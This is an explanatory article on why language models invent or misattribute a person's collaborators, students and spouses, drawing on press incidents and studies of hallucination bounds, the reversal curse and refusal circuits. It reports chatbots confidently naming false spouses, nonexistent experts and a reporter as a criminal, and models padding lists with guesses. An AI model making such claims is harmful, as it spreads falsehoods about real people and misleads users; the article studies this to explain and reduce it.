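# Invented collaborators and students: why language models name the wrong people, and how curated sources correct them

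## What it means for a model to invent a person's associates

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are computer programs that write text in reply to questions or instructions. People ask them who supervised a scientist's doctorate, who wrote papers with her or whom she married, and some of the names the models give are false. The usual word for this sort of error is hallucination, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) define in *HAD* as output that looks credible but is factually wrong, or unfaithful to the text that came with the question. Here, an associate is anyone tied to a person by a stated relation, such as a coauthor, student, adviser, colleague or spouse.

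The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact News-USA Today, the site published another story quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director. EFF's post, which Techdirt republished later that month, leaves open whether a language model or a person made up the names. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that models do fall back on stock experts such as "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen".

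The evidence that AI was involved is better in an earlier episode. In September 2025, EFF described bogus quotations that the news site WinBuzzer had attributed to two real EFF staff members. WinBuzzer's editor, who used AI tools for research and citations, conceded that it "must be a case of AI slop". In the same post, EFF described an Arabian Post article that quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF. Nobody at EFF remembered a colleague of that name, and EFF could find no Linh Nguyen working in digital privacy.

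When a chatbot gives the name directly, there is no doubt where the name came from. In February 2025 Ben Fritz, the AI editor of the Wall Street Journal, wrote that various models had told him he was married to a tennis influencer, to a woman from Iowa and to a writer he had never met. Al-Sibai, in *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, retold the story for the site Futurism and tried more names. Gemini gave Al-Sibai, who was unmarried, a husband called Ahmad Durak Sibai, which is the name of a Syrian painter who was born in 1935 and appears to have died in the 1980s. Claude generally declined to answer. When Okemwa, in *AI gone wild*, tried to repeat the experiment, ChatGPT replied that public information did not indicate his marital status. Journalists have every reason to print the strangest replies they get, so these cases show that the error happens but reveal very little about how often.

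### Where a model's names can come from

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far, and it writes by picking one continuation after another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the two stages of building one. During pretraining, developers adjust a base model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns the patterns of a very large body of text. During post-training, they refine the base model, often to reduce hallucinations.

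A trained model's weights contain no list of people that the program could look up. What the model can reproduce about a person without consulting a source is its parametric memory ("parameter" is another word for weight), and an answer from that memory alone is a closed-book answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none searched the web. GPT-4o gave a title and the date 2002, DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but no chatbot had the right title or year. A closed-book list of someone's students can go wrong in the same way, with plausible but wrong names.

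The other place a name can come from is the context. This is all the text the model can read while it answers: the question, the earlier conversation and any documents the user or the software has added. Grounding means putting a source in the context and having the model answer from it. A chatbot does a version of this when it searches the web and summarizes what it finds.

A model may also abstain by declining to give a name or saying that the answer is unknown. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and uses "partial abstention" for replies that decline and then guess anyway. Requests for a researcher's coauthors produce both kinds of reply. Among the replies printed in *Remembering Unequally* (2025), one from DeepSeek R1 declines and recommends PubMed or Google Scholar. Another passage offers a "speculative response" after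 the disclaimer, and a third contains the placeholder Jane M. Doe, with advice to substitute verified names. When asked for a list, a model can more usefully give the names it has good grounds for, perhaps only two, and add that there may be others.

### Four kinds of error

A name is invented if no one with that name can be found who fits the description. A shared name isn't enough, since many people must be called Sarah Chen. EFF's two checks on Linh Nguyen, asking the supposed employer and then searching the field, are a reasonable way to test this. Xu and colleagues call such a name a fabricated entity and distinguish it from false claims about real entities.

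A misattributed name belongs to a real person who does not have the stated relation. In *I have had more wives than Henry VIII*, the Irish columnist Fintan O'Toole (2025) writes that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with search results) had at various times named the critic Maya Jaggi and the journalist Aoife Moore, among others, as his wife. They also invented a brother, Ryan, and a sister, Jade. A careless reader who searches for Aoife Moore will find a well-known journalist and may be reassured, whereas a search for Jade O'Toole, sister of Fintan, finds no such person. A misattribution also spreads a falsehood about a second living person. Wikipedia listed another of the false wives, the travel writer Dervla Murphy, as O'Toole's spouse until 2024, so a model could have picked up that marriage from a faulty source.

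Sometimes a model names a real associate but gets the role wrong. ChatGPT told Al-Sibai that two Futurism staff members were married to each other; they were colleagues, each married to somebody else. Microsoft's Copilot made a more damaging mistake of this type when it blamed Bernklau, a German court reporter, for crimes whose trials he had covered (Nieman Lab, 2024). In academia, supervisors usually publish with their students, so a model can easily mistake a coauthor for a student. Even "student" covers more than one relation. Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, has separate properties for "doctoral advisor", "student" and "student of". *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (2026), a study of mathematicians' lineages, warns that these are not synonyms, because "student of" records only that one person taught another. Someone who attended a professor's lectures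 may therefore count as the professor's student but not as a doctoral student.

A wrong role is a form of misattribution, since the person is real and the stated relation is false, but it deserves separate treatment because a check for any connection between the two people won't catch it. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes an entity error, which a different name would fix, from a relation error, which needs a different verb or preposition. Correcting an invented entity usually means deleting it.

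The remaining error is taking facts from a different person with the same or nearly the same name. "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" has several correct answers, one for each Michael Jordan, and *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) found that models given documents about several people with one name often merged them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) includes a biography of "Dick Hanley" that a Llama model wrote. Even with Wikipedia passages to work from, the model combined a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football figure's death year, 1970. FActScore, a common measure that checks each claim separately against Wikipedia, gave the paragraph 100% despite the error. O'Toole's case includes a looser version, since some of his false family (the actress Siân Phillips, three grown-up children) belonged to the actor Peter O'Toole, who shares only his surname.

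### Professor R and her six students

Suppose Professor R has supervised six doctoral students, and someone asks a chatbot, with web search switched off, to name them. The chatbot lists five names.

| Name given | Who bears it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A doctoral student of R | Correct |
| B | A coauthor of R who never studied under her | Wrong role |
| C | A doctoral student of R's colleague | Misattributed name |
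| D | Nobody traceable | Invented name |
| E | Nobody traceable | Invented name |

None of the five comes from a namesake. One would if the model had drawn on facts about another Professor R at another university.

Two fractions describe the quality of such an answer. Write G for the set of names given and T for the set of true names. In the notation of *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025):

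precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|, and recall = |G ∩ T| / |T|.

Precision is the share of the names given that are correct, here 1/5. Recall is the share of the true names that the answer gives, here 1/6. F1 combines the two into a single score, their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which for Professor R is 2/11, or about 0.18. If the model had named only A, precision would have been 1 and recall still 1/6. If it had abstained, recall would have been 0 and precision undefined, because there would be no names to divide by.

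These measures count B, C, D and E as equally wrong, although B is a real collaborator and E does not exist. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked models who wrote academic papers and sorted the names into matches, hallucinations (names not on the true list) and unretrieved names (true authors the model left out). Professor R's answer would score one match, four hallucinations and five unretrieved names. A "hallucination" in this sense may well be a living scientist. The scoring can also be too lenient, because it accepts a match when the surname and first initial agree. That is sensible for "J. Smith", but it would also count Wei Zhang as a match for Wen Zhang.

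### Why a list is harder than a single name

"Who supervised Professor R's doctorate?" normally has one or two answers, but "Who were her students?" could have none, six or sixty, so a model has to determine how many names to give as well as which ones. Zhong and colleagues found that models judge the number poorly when listing a paper's authors. For single-author papers, models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. For papers with eleven or more authors, they gave 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were false. The lists grew with the true number of authors, but not steeply enough, so models padded the short ones. The test was closed-book and its instructions did not allow models to abstain, which probably made the padding worse than it would be in a chatbot that can decline to answer.

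Adding a name to a list improves its expected precision only if that name is more likely to be correct than the average name already there. Suppose the model adds a sixth name to Professor R's list, with probability q of being right. Expected precision changes from 1/5 to (1 + q)/6, which is higher only if q is above 1/5. Recall, however, never falls when a list gets longer, so anyone who judges answers by how many true students they contain will prefer the longest list, no matter how many wrong names it includes.

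The chance of a wholly correct list also shrinks with every entry. If a model had a 90% chance of being right on each of six names, independently, it would get all six right about 53% of the time. *TCMQA* (2026) reports a similar drop on a multiple-choice test of traditional Chinese medicine. The best model scored 79.5% on questions with one correct option and 55.0% on those with several, where only the exact set earned credit. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the stronger models, chose about the right number of options, with precision and recall both above 90%, and its errors were usually slightly wrong sets. A much smaller model chose too few, with 81% precision but 42% recall. All of these models were choosing from listed options, which a question about Professor R's students does not provide.

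List length had only a modest effect on F1 in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), which tested 34 models on 9,045 questions about subjects such as sports, films and politics, each with three to ten correct items. This is compatible with the arithmetic above, since F1 gives credit for each correct name and a long list can be mostly right. Providing a source made a much larger difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 out of 100 closed-book and 84.7 with the relevant Wikipedia page in its context, and each of the other eight models that took both versions of the test gained at least 34 points. The models could compile a list reasonably well once they had the facts, so most of the closed-book shortfall comes from parametric memory.

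## Why models fail to store who worked with or studied under whom

When a model cannot name someone's adviser, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored in a form that the question does not retrieve. The argument that the fact is missing is mostly statistical, and it applies even when the training text contains no errors.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison before. But no rule determines what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, so a model can't infer it from training text that doesn't state it. Who supervised a doctorate is largely arbitrary in this sense. A student's department and subject narrow the possibilities, but seldom to one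 professor.

To estimate how many arbitrary facts a training set misses, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They count the facts that appear exactly once and divide by the number of statements. This works because a new statement from the same source is almost like a statement removed at random from the training set. The chance that the remaining text lacks the removed statement's fact equals the share of statements whose fact appears only once. So if a fifth of the statements contain such facts, about a fifth of new statements will concern facts that the training text doesn't contain.

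Some facts appear only once even in a text collection that covers much of the web. Developers remove duplicates, and in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears once no matter how large the collection grows. The acknowledgements page of an obscure thesis could easily be the only place that names the supervisor.

A model could omit facts it lacks, but calibration leads a base model to invent some of them. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. The text that a base model learns to imitate keeps introducing people whose advisers the model has never encountered. A calibrated model therefore writes "X studied under Y" about as often as people do, even when it has no information about Y and can only pick a plausible name.

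### From judging an answer to generating one

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result with an argument that also covers questions and "I don't know" replies. They compare generating an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. In their test, half the answers are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to judge them by counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

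Misjudgments on this test correspond to errors in the model's own writing. If a false answer has a probability above the threshold, the model will produce that falsehood at least that often. If a true answer falls below the threshold, the reasoning takes one more step. A calibrated model gives the below-threshold answers, taken together, about as much probability as the training distribution does. The few true answers among them can account for only a little of it, so most of it goes to false ones. Adding the two cases gives

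error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − max|V| / min|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid answers to a question, and E is the set of wrong ones. The ratio divides the largest number of valid answers by the smallest number of wrong ones, so it is tiny when thousands of wrong names are plausible. δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to above-threshold answers and the total the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that adjustment.

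Now consider questions that the training data never answers. Since the training process had no information about the answer, one can imagine someone drawing the right answer at random after training had finished. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it can then do no better on average than a coin toss, with a misjudgment rate of one half, and the factor of 2 turns this into an error rate of one. The share of such questions is close to the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

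error rate ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ.

The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question (the right answer and "I don't know"). The term with N accounts for random variation in a finite sample.

### The bound for advisers

Suppose that a training set has 100 million statements, each naming one person's adviser, and that 20 million of them concern people whose adviser no other statement gives. The singleton rate is 0.20. If every question has 10,000 plausible wrong answers, the second term is 0.0002. The finite-sample term is (35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000, or about 0.015. This leaves

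error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0002 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.185 − δ.

A perfectly calibrated base model would thus name a wrong adviser at least 18.5% of the time, if questions about each person came up as often as they do in the training text. It need not do much worse, because Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorizes every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses among the candidates with equal probability, and their upper bound on its error rate here is about 20.1%.

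That algorithm gets all 20 million one-off cases right. It errs on people whose adviser the training text never states, and the one-off cases only indicate how common such people are. The bound also depends on the size of the training set. With 10,000 statements instead of 100 million, the finite-sample term would be 0.90 and the bound would fall below zero, so we could infer nothing about the model from it.

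The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each right answer is drawn at random from the candidates, independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or varied wordings. Partial patterns are a harder problem for the bound. If a student's department narrows the candidates to twelve professors, the second term becomes 2/11, or 0.18, which leaves the bound close to zero. Yet a model picking one of the twelve at random would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, so the formula understates the error rate in such cases.

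The result applies only to base models because it depends on calibration. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors, but it is not calibrated. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, although tests that reward guessing have the opposite effect.

### What carries over to a list of students

The singleton bound requires exactly one right answer per question, so it covers "Who supervised X?" but not "Who were Professor R's students?" The more general inequality allows several valid answers. If the model has to name one student, and no professor has more than 60, the ratio term rises only to 61/10,000. But the step from singletons to misjudgments fails. The training text may mention three of R's six students, and her question then counts as answered although half the names are missing.

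Kalai and Vempala's earlier version avoids this difficulty because it counts facts and contains no questions. "A studied under R" is one fact and "B studied under R" is another. With at least 99% probability,

rate of false statements ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7 / √n,

where n is the number of training documents. Take 100 million documents with 20 million one-off facts, as before, and suppose there are 40 million true student–adviser pairs and 40 trillion possible false ones. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0007, and the bound is about 0.199 minus miscalibration. This version needs a regularity assumption, that no unseen fact is far more likely than the average unseen one. It also describes statements that a model writes unprompted, so it guarantees nothing about the reply to a direct question about R. The cause carries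 over to lists of students, but the number does not: the more of R's students the training text leaves out, the more a full list depends on guessing.

By this account, models should name coauthors more accurately than supervisors or students. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, since authors' CVs, institutional pages and competing indexes all list the same papers. Each full listing also repeats a paper's authors together, whereas a supervision may be recorded in only one place. Kalai and Vempala allow that a model with limited capacity could still get repeated facts wrong, and Zhong and colleagues counted many false authors, which suggests that repetition is not enough to prevent errors.

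### Whom models recognize

Outsiders cannot count singletons in the training data of most commercial models, but they can ask the models about people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. Each prompt gave a name with a short description of the person's role, affiliation and field, asked what the model knew, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognize the name. Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged the replies against a reference profile. A reply passed only if it contained at least one specific, true fact that was hard to guess and was not in the description, so a fluent biography of a namesake failed. The score, NameRank, is the share of the 36 models whose replies pass.

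| Group | NameRank | Roughly how many of 36 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fields medalists (a top prize in mathematics) | 0.96 | 35 |
| Originators of named methods | 0.65 | 23 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 20 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 14 |
| Gold medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 | 4 |
| Authors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 | 3 |
| Fictional people | 0.02 or less | Fewer than 1 |

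The working researchers had between 500 and 30,000 citations each, so they were better known than most former doctoral students. Even so, more than half of the models did not recognize a typical one. The h-index, a conventional measure of standing that combines a researcher's output and citations, explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition among them. Li and Shi conclude that models mainly recognize people whose names are attached to a distinctively named piece of work.

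OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the model's abilities and safety testing. Its authors are accomplished engineers, but public text often mentions them only in a long list of contributors. To test whether they were too recent for some models to recognize, Li and Shi compared models whose training data ended before the card's publication in August 2025 with models whose data ended after it. Recognition was 0.05 among the earlier models and 0.04 among the later ones, while it rose by 0.16 for established comparison groups. Recognition of the DeepSeek-V3 technical report's authors rose from 0.01 to 0.12, but their comparison groups gained 0.35. A training cutoff after publication doesn't prove that a model trained on the document, but the availability of these contributor lists seems to have done very little to help models recognize the people on them.

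Students who appear only on a laboratory's alumni page are in a similar position, and probably a worse one, because far fewer sites copy such a page. The comparison is indirect, however, because the study measures what models know about a person beyond the role, not whether they can produce the names on a list. The same description accompanied all 80 names from the system card, and repeating it earned no credit, so a model could have memorized the whole roster and still scored zero. The study also excludes retrieval, so its results do not apply to a chatbot that finds and reads the alumni page while answering.

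Li and Shi also compared how often replies about a person mentioned their product with how often replies about the product mentioned the person. All the substantive replies about Aman Sanger mentioned Cursor, the coding tool he helped create, but none of the replies about Cursor mentioned Sanger. For Harrison Chase and his software library LangChain, the figures were 100% and 22%. There is little reason to name a product's creator in a 150-word description of it, so these counts don't show whether the models could have done so if asked.

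### Knowing the adviser but not the students

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that training a model on "A is B" does not by itself enable it to produce A when given B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts had the name first and 30 had the description first, each in 30 wordings.

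Given a description, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first, and never if it had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and a much bigger dataset did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, as in "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" (Tom Cruise), it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. They call this evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

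Their explanation is that training on "A's adviser is B" makes B more likely after A but does not make A more likely after B. Theses and short biographies tend to introduce the student before the supervisor. A model could therefore learn a supervisor's name from six students' biographies and still be unable to list those students when asked about the supervisor. The failure disappears if the statement is in the context, where GPT-4 reversed it easily.

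Reversing a relation means inverting the relation as well as swapping the names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines success as predicting A from B under the proper inverse relation. For example, "A studied under B" implies that B taught A, not that B studied under A. Relations between coauthors or spouses are the same in both directions, but the order of names in the training text can still matter.

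Changes to training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversal tasks. They note that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text because so many facts are rare; a rare fact may appear in only one order.

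These remedies do not seem to teach a model a single fact that it can recall in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal representations of models that had learned to reverse facts and found signs that they stored the two directions separately. Reversal worked only when training had explicitly required the model to predict the name it was later asked to recall. For a model to name Professor R's students, its training therefore has to include predicting each student's name, not just R's.

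### Telling absent facts from unrecalled ones

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that recent models store more than they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the article's text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model usually answers four separate questions about it correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but all four for it to count as recalled.

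Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, but it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The direction of the question mattered less than in the older experiments. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. That gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when GPT-5 could write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Across the models designed for such reasoning, writing it out recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but not recalled.

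Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models chose from several options. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it. A simpler explanation, which also fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' separate entries, is that multiple choice gives the model the student's name, so it can use the forward fact, "A's adviser is R", to pick the right option. The model doesn't have that name to work from when it is asked to list R's students.

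These results do not show that models have stored nearly everyone's students. Developers are likely to favor Wikipedia in training, and it covers relatively prominent subjects. The study also kept only questions with a single answer, which would exclude most questions about a professor's students. For people known only from a roster, the more likely explanation is still that the model never stored the relationship.

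Rewording the question is another way to separate the cases. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put trivia and factual questions to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without any sources. When an answer was wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and settings for how the model picks its words. They called the error recoverable, or a "semantic illusion", if any attempt produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every attempt produced a confident wrong answer. With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were confabulations.

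The 62% is a generous estimate of what the models knew, because a single correct answer was enough, even if it was a lucky guess. But a confabulation does not prove that the fact is absent, since an untried wording might still bring it out. This result is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that phrasing had no significant effect, because they compared overall performance under two styles of wording, and rewording can fix some answers and spoil others without changing the average.

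Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The recoverable share barely changed, at 64%. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and in nearly all the remaining cases the models expressed uncertainty at least once.

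## How a model comes to answer instead of saying it does not know

Kim and colleagues' models confabulated far less once they were invited to say "I don't know", so they seem to have some internal sign of which questions they can answer. Researchers have found such a sign, but it mainly tracks whether the model recognizes the name in the question, which is a poor guide to whether it has the fact needed to answer.

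### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched these activations for patterns that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, many of which have a recognizable meaning.

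They first asked Gemma 2, a family of fairly small Google models, about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. For all four types, some patterns were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one pattern was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

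Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these patterns affect the model's behavior by altering them and asking the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused almost every question when they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, and far fewer than usual when they removed that pattern from its weights. When they strengthened the "known" pattern, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

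The patterns came from the base model, which had not yet been trained when to refuse, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training thus appears to connect refusal to a distinction the base model already makes. But the connection is loose. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned toward "yes".

### Refusal as the starting point

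*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes between reading a name and declining to answer. Anthropic published the paper in March 2025 in its online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The company's researchers broke the model's activations into features (patterns with a recognizable meaning) and worked out which features strengthen or weaken which others.

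In one example, the researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure by that name. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which become active whenever the text has the form of a user's question to an assistant, so refusal is the default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, also seems to be active by default when a name appears, and it adds to the first.

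When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". The researchers reproduced this effect by strengthening the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Claude makes similar guesses when it is given an unfinished sentence instead of a question. Given the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it continued with pickleball.

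The same mechanism can misfire. When the researchers asked Claude for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known specialist in deep learning, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Claude said that it could not confidently name a paper. For Karpathy, several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and Claude refused to answer when the researchers suppressed them far enough. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though Claude could not recall a paper of his, and a famous deep-learning paper was then a reasonable guess.

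This is a single case, and the researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. They had to change features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. Still, their results agree with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who worked with other companies' models. All of these models are old or small by current standards, so the details may differ in the leading ones.

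### Recognizing a person without knowing the facts

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared this internal signal with the replies of four Polish models called Bielik, which have 1.5 to 11 billion weights. For the main test, Brzezinka gave each model the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes and asked in Polish who each person was. Just before each answer began, Brzezinka measured how concentrated each layer's activity was in a few neurons rather than spread across many.

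The results are AUROC scores (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. Here, AUROC is the probability that the number ranks a random famous name and a random invented name in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Bielik's activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. There are 42 × 42 = 1,764 possible pairs, so a score of 0.95 means that about 1,676 are in the right order.

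Two checks make it unlikely that odd spellings explain the result. The length of the names in tokens scored only 0.61 to 0.68, and the activations separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well, at 0.97 to 1.00. They were much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82. The signal therefore indicates whether a name appeared often in the model's training data, so it can't establish that a person exists.

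The models' replies barely reflected this signal. Brzezinka collected five answers per name from each model, 2,520 in all, and an automated audit found two refusals and one hedged answer. A third of the answers were about famous athletes, for whom a refusal would usually be wrong, but the other 1,680 were about people who were obscure or did not exist. The prompt demanded a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals but did not rule them out. Under the same prompt, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka concludes that Bielik's behavior reflects how its developers tuned it.

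Recognition was also a poor predictor of whether an answer would be correct. Under strict grading, the largest Bielik model answered correctly all five times for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Under more lenient grading, the counts were 33 and 6. Models often identified the athlete correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who never won one. Within the famous group, no internal measure reliably separated correct answers from false ones.

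Models may also have a second signal, which tracks whether the answer itself is correct. Ferrando and colleagues found a pattern in a small Gemma chat model that distinguished upcoming errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. That is better than chance but well below the scores for recognizing a name, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Why a famous professor is a risky subject

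Suppose Professor R is well known and her six students are not. The question "Who were Professor R's students?" contains a name the model recognizes, which would tend to suppress the default refusal, as Karpathy's name did. But the students may be missing from parametric memory, or the model may be able to recall the link only when given a student's name. If the question is "Who supervised A?", where A is one of the students, the name is unfamiliar and the model is more likely to refuse. A model should therefore be more likely to invent students for a famous professor than an adviser for an obscure student.

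This is an inference, since the experiments on familiarity used questions about athletes, films and papers, and none about a professor's students. It also applies only to professors the model recognizes, and Li and Shi's results suggest that it does not recognize many working researchers.

The best support comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who divided false answers into two types. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with any plausible city. They call this an unassociated hallucination. If it writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real and strong link between Obama and Chicago, and they call this an associated hallucination. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's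 predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

They ran 12,293 questions on each of two small models and grouped the subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
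| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model was much more accurate overall about famous subjects, but it also made associated errors about them more often. Associated errors were harder to detect because the model's activations looked much as they do when it recalls a true fact. Methods that look for errors in the activations scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Even among the most-viewed subjects, however, associated errors made up only about 29% of all errors, so many false answers about famous people must have another cause.

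Professor R's fame would help a model name her students if it came with text about them. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), the best predictor of a model's accuracy is how often the subject and the correct answer occur together. Thousands of pages about a professor's theorem or textbook can make her name familiar to the model without mentioning anyone she supervised.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also suggests that fame alone does not cause wrong answers. In its test, models had to choose between two scientists, and every model did better when at least one of the two ranked in the top 1% for fame. For one GPT model, the error rate was 5.1% in those cases and 10.9% otherwise. Associations with an institution, award, role or field misled the models when they outweighed the decisive detail in the question. The test concerns the fame of the possible answers, whereas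 Professor R is the subject of the question, so it bears on her case only indirectly. Still, it suggests that the risk depends on the gap between how familiar her name is and how much the model has stored about her students.

If so, moderately well-known people might be risky too. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for places in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests. They asked models about invented businesses and events in cities and countries whose names appear rarely, moderately often or often in books. They suggest that a model can tell when it lacks knowledge of a rare place and knows enough about a common one to reject the invention, but is unsure about places in between and so refuses less. However, their account is contradictory. They report that models accepted the fewest inventions for the middle group, then explain why models hallucinate more there. The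 idea is plausible for moderately well-known professors, but this experiment can't be counted as evidence for it.

### Why tests reward guessing

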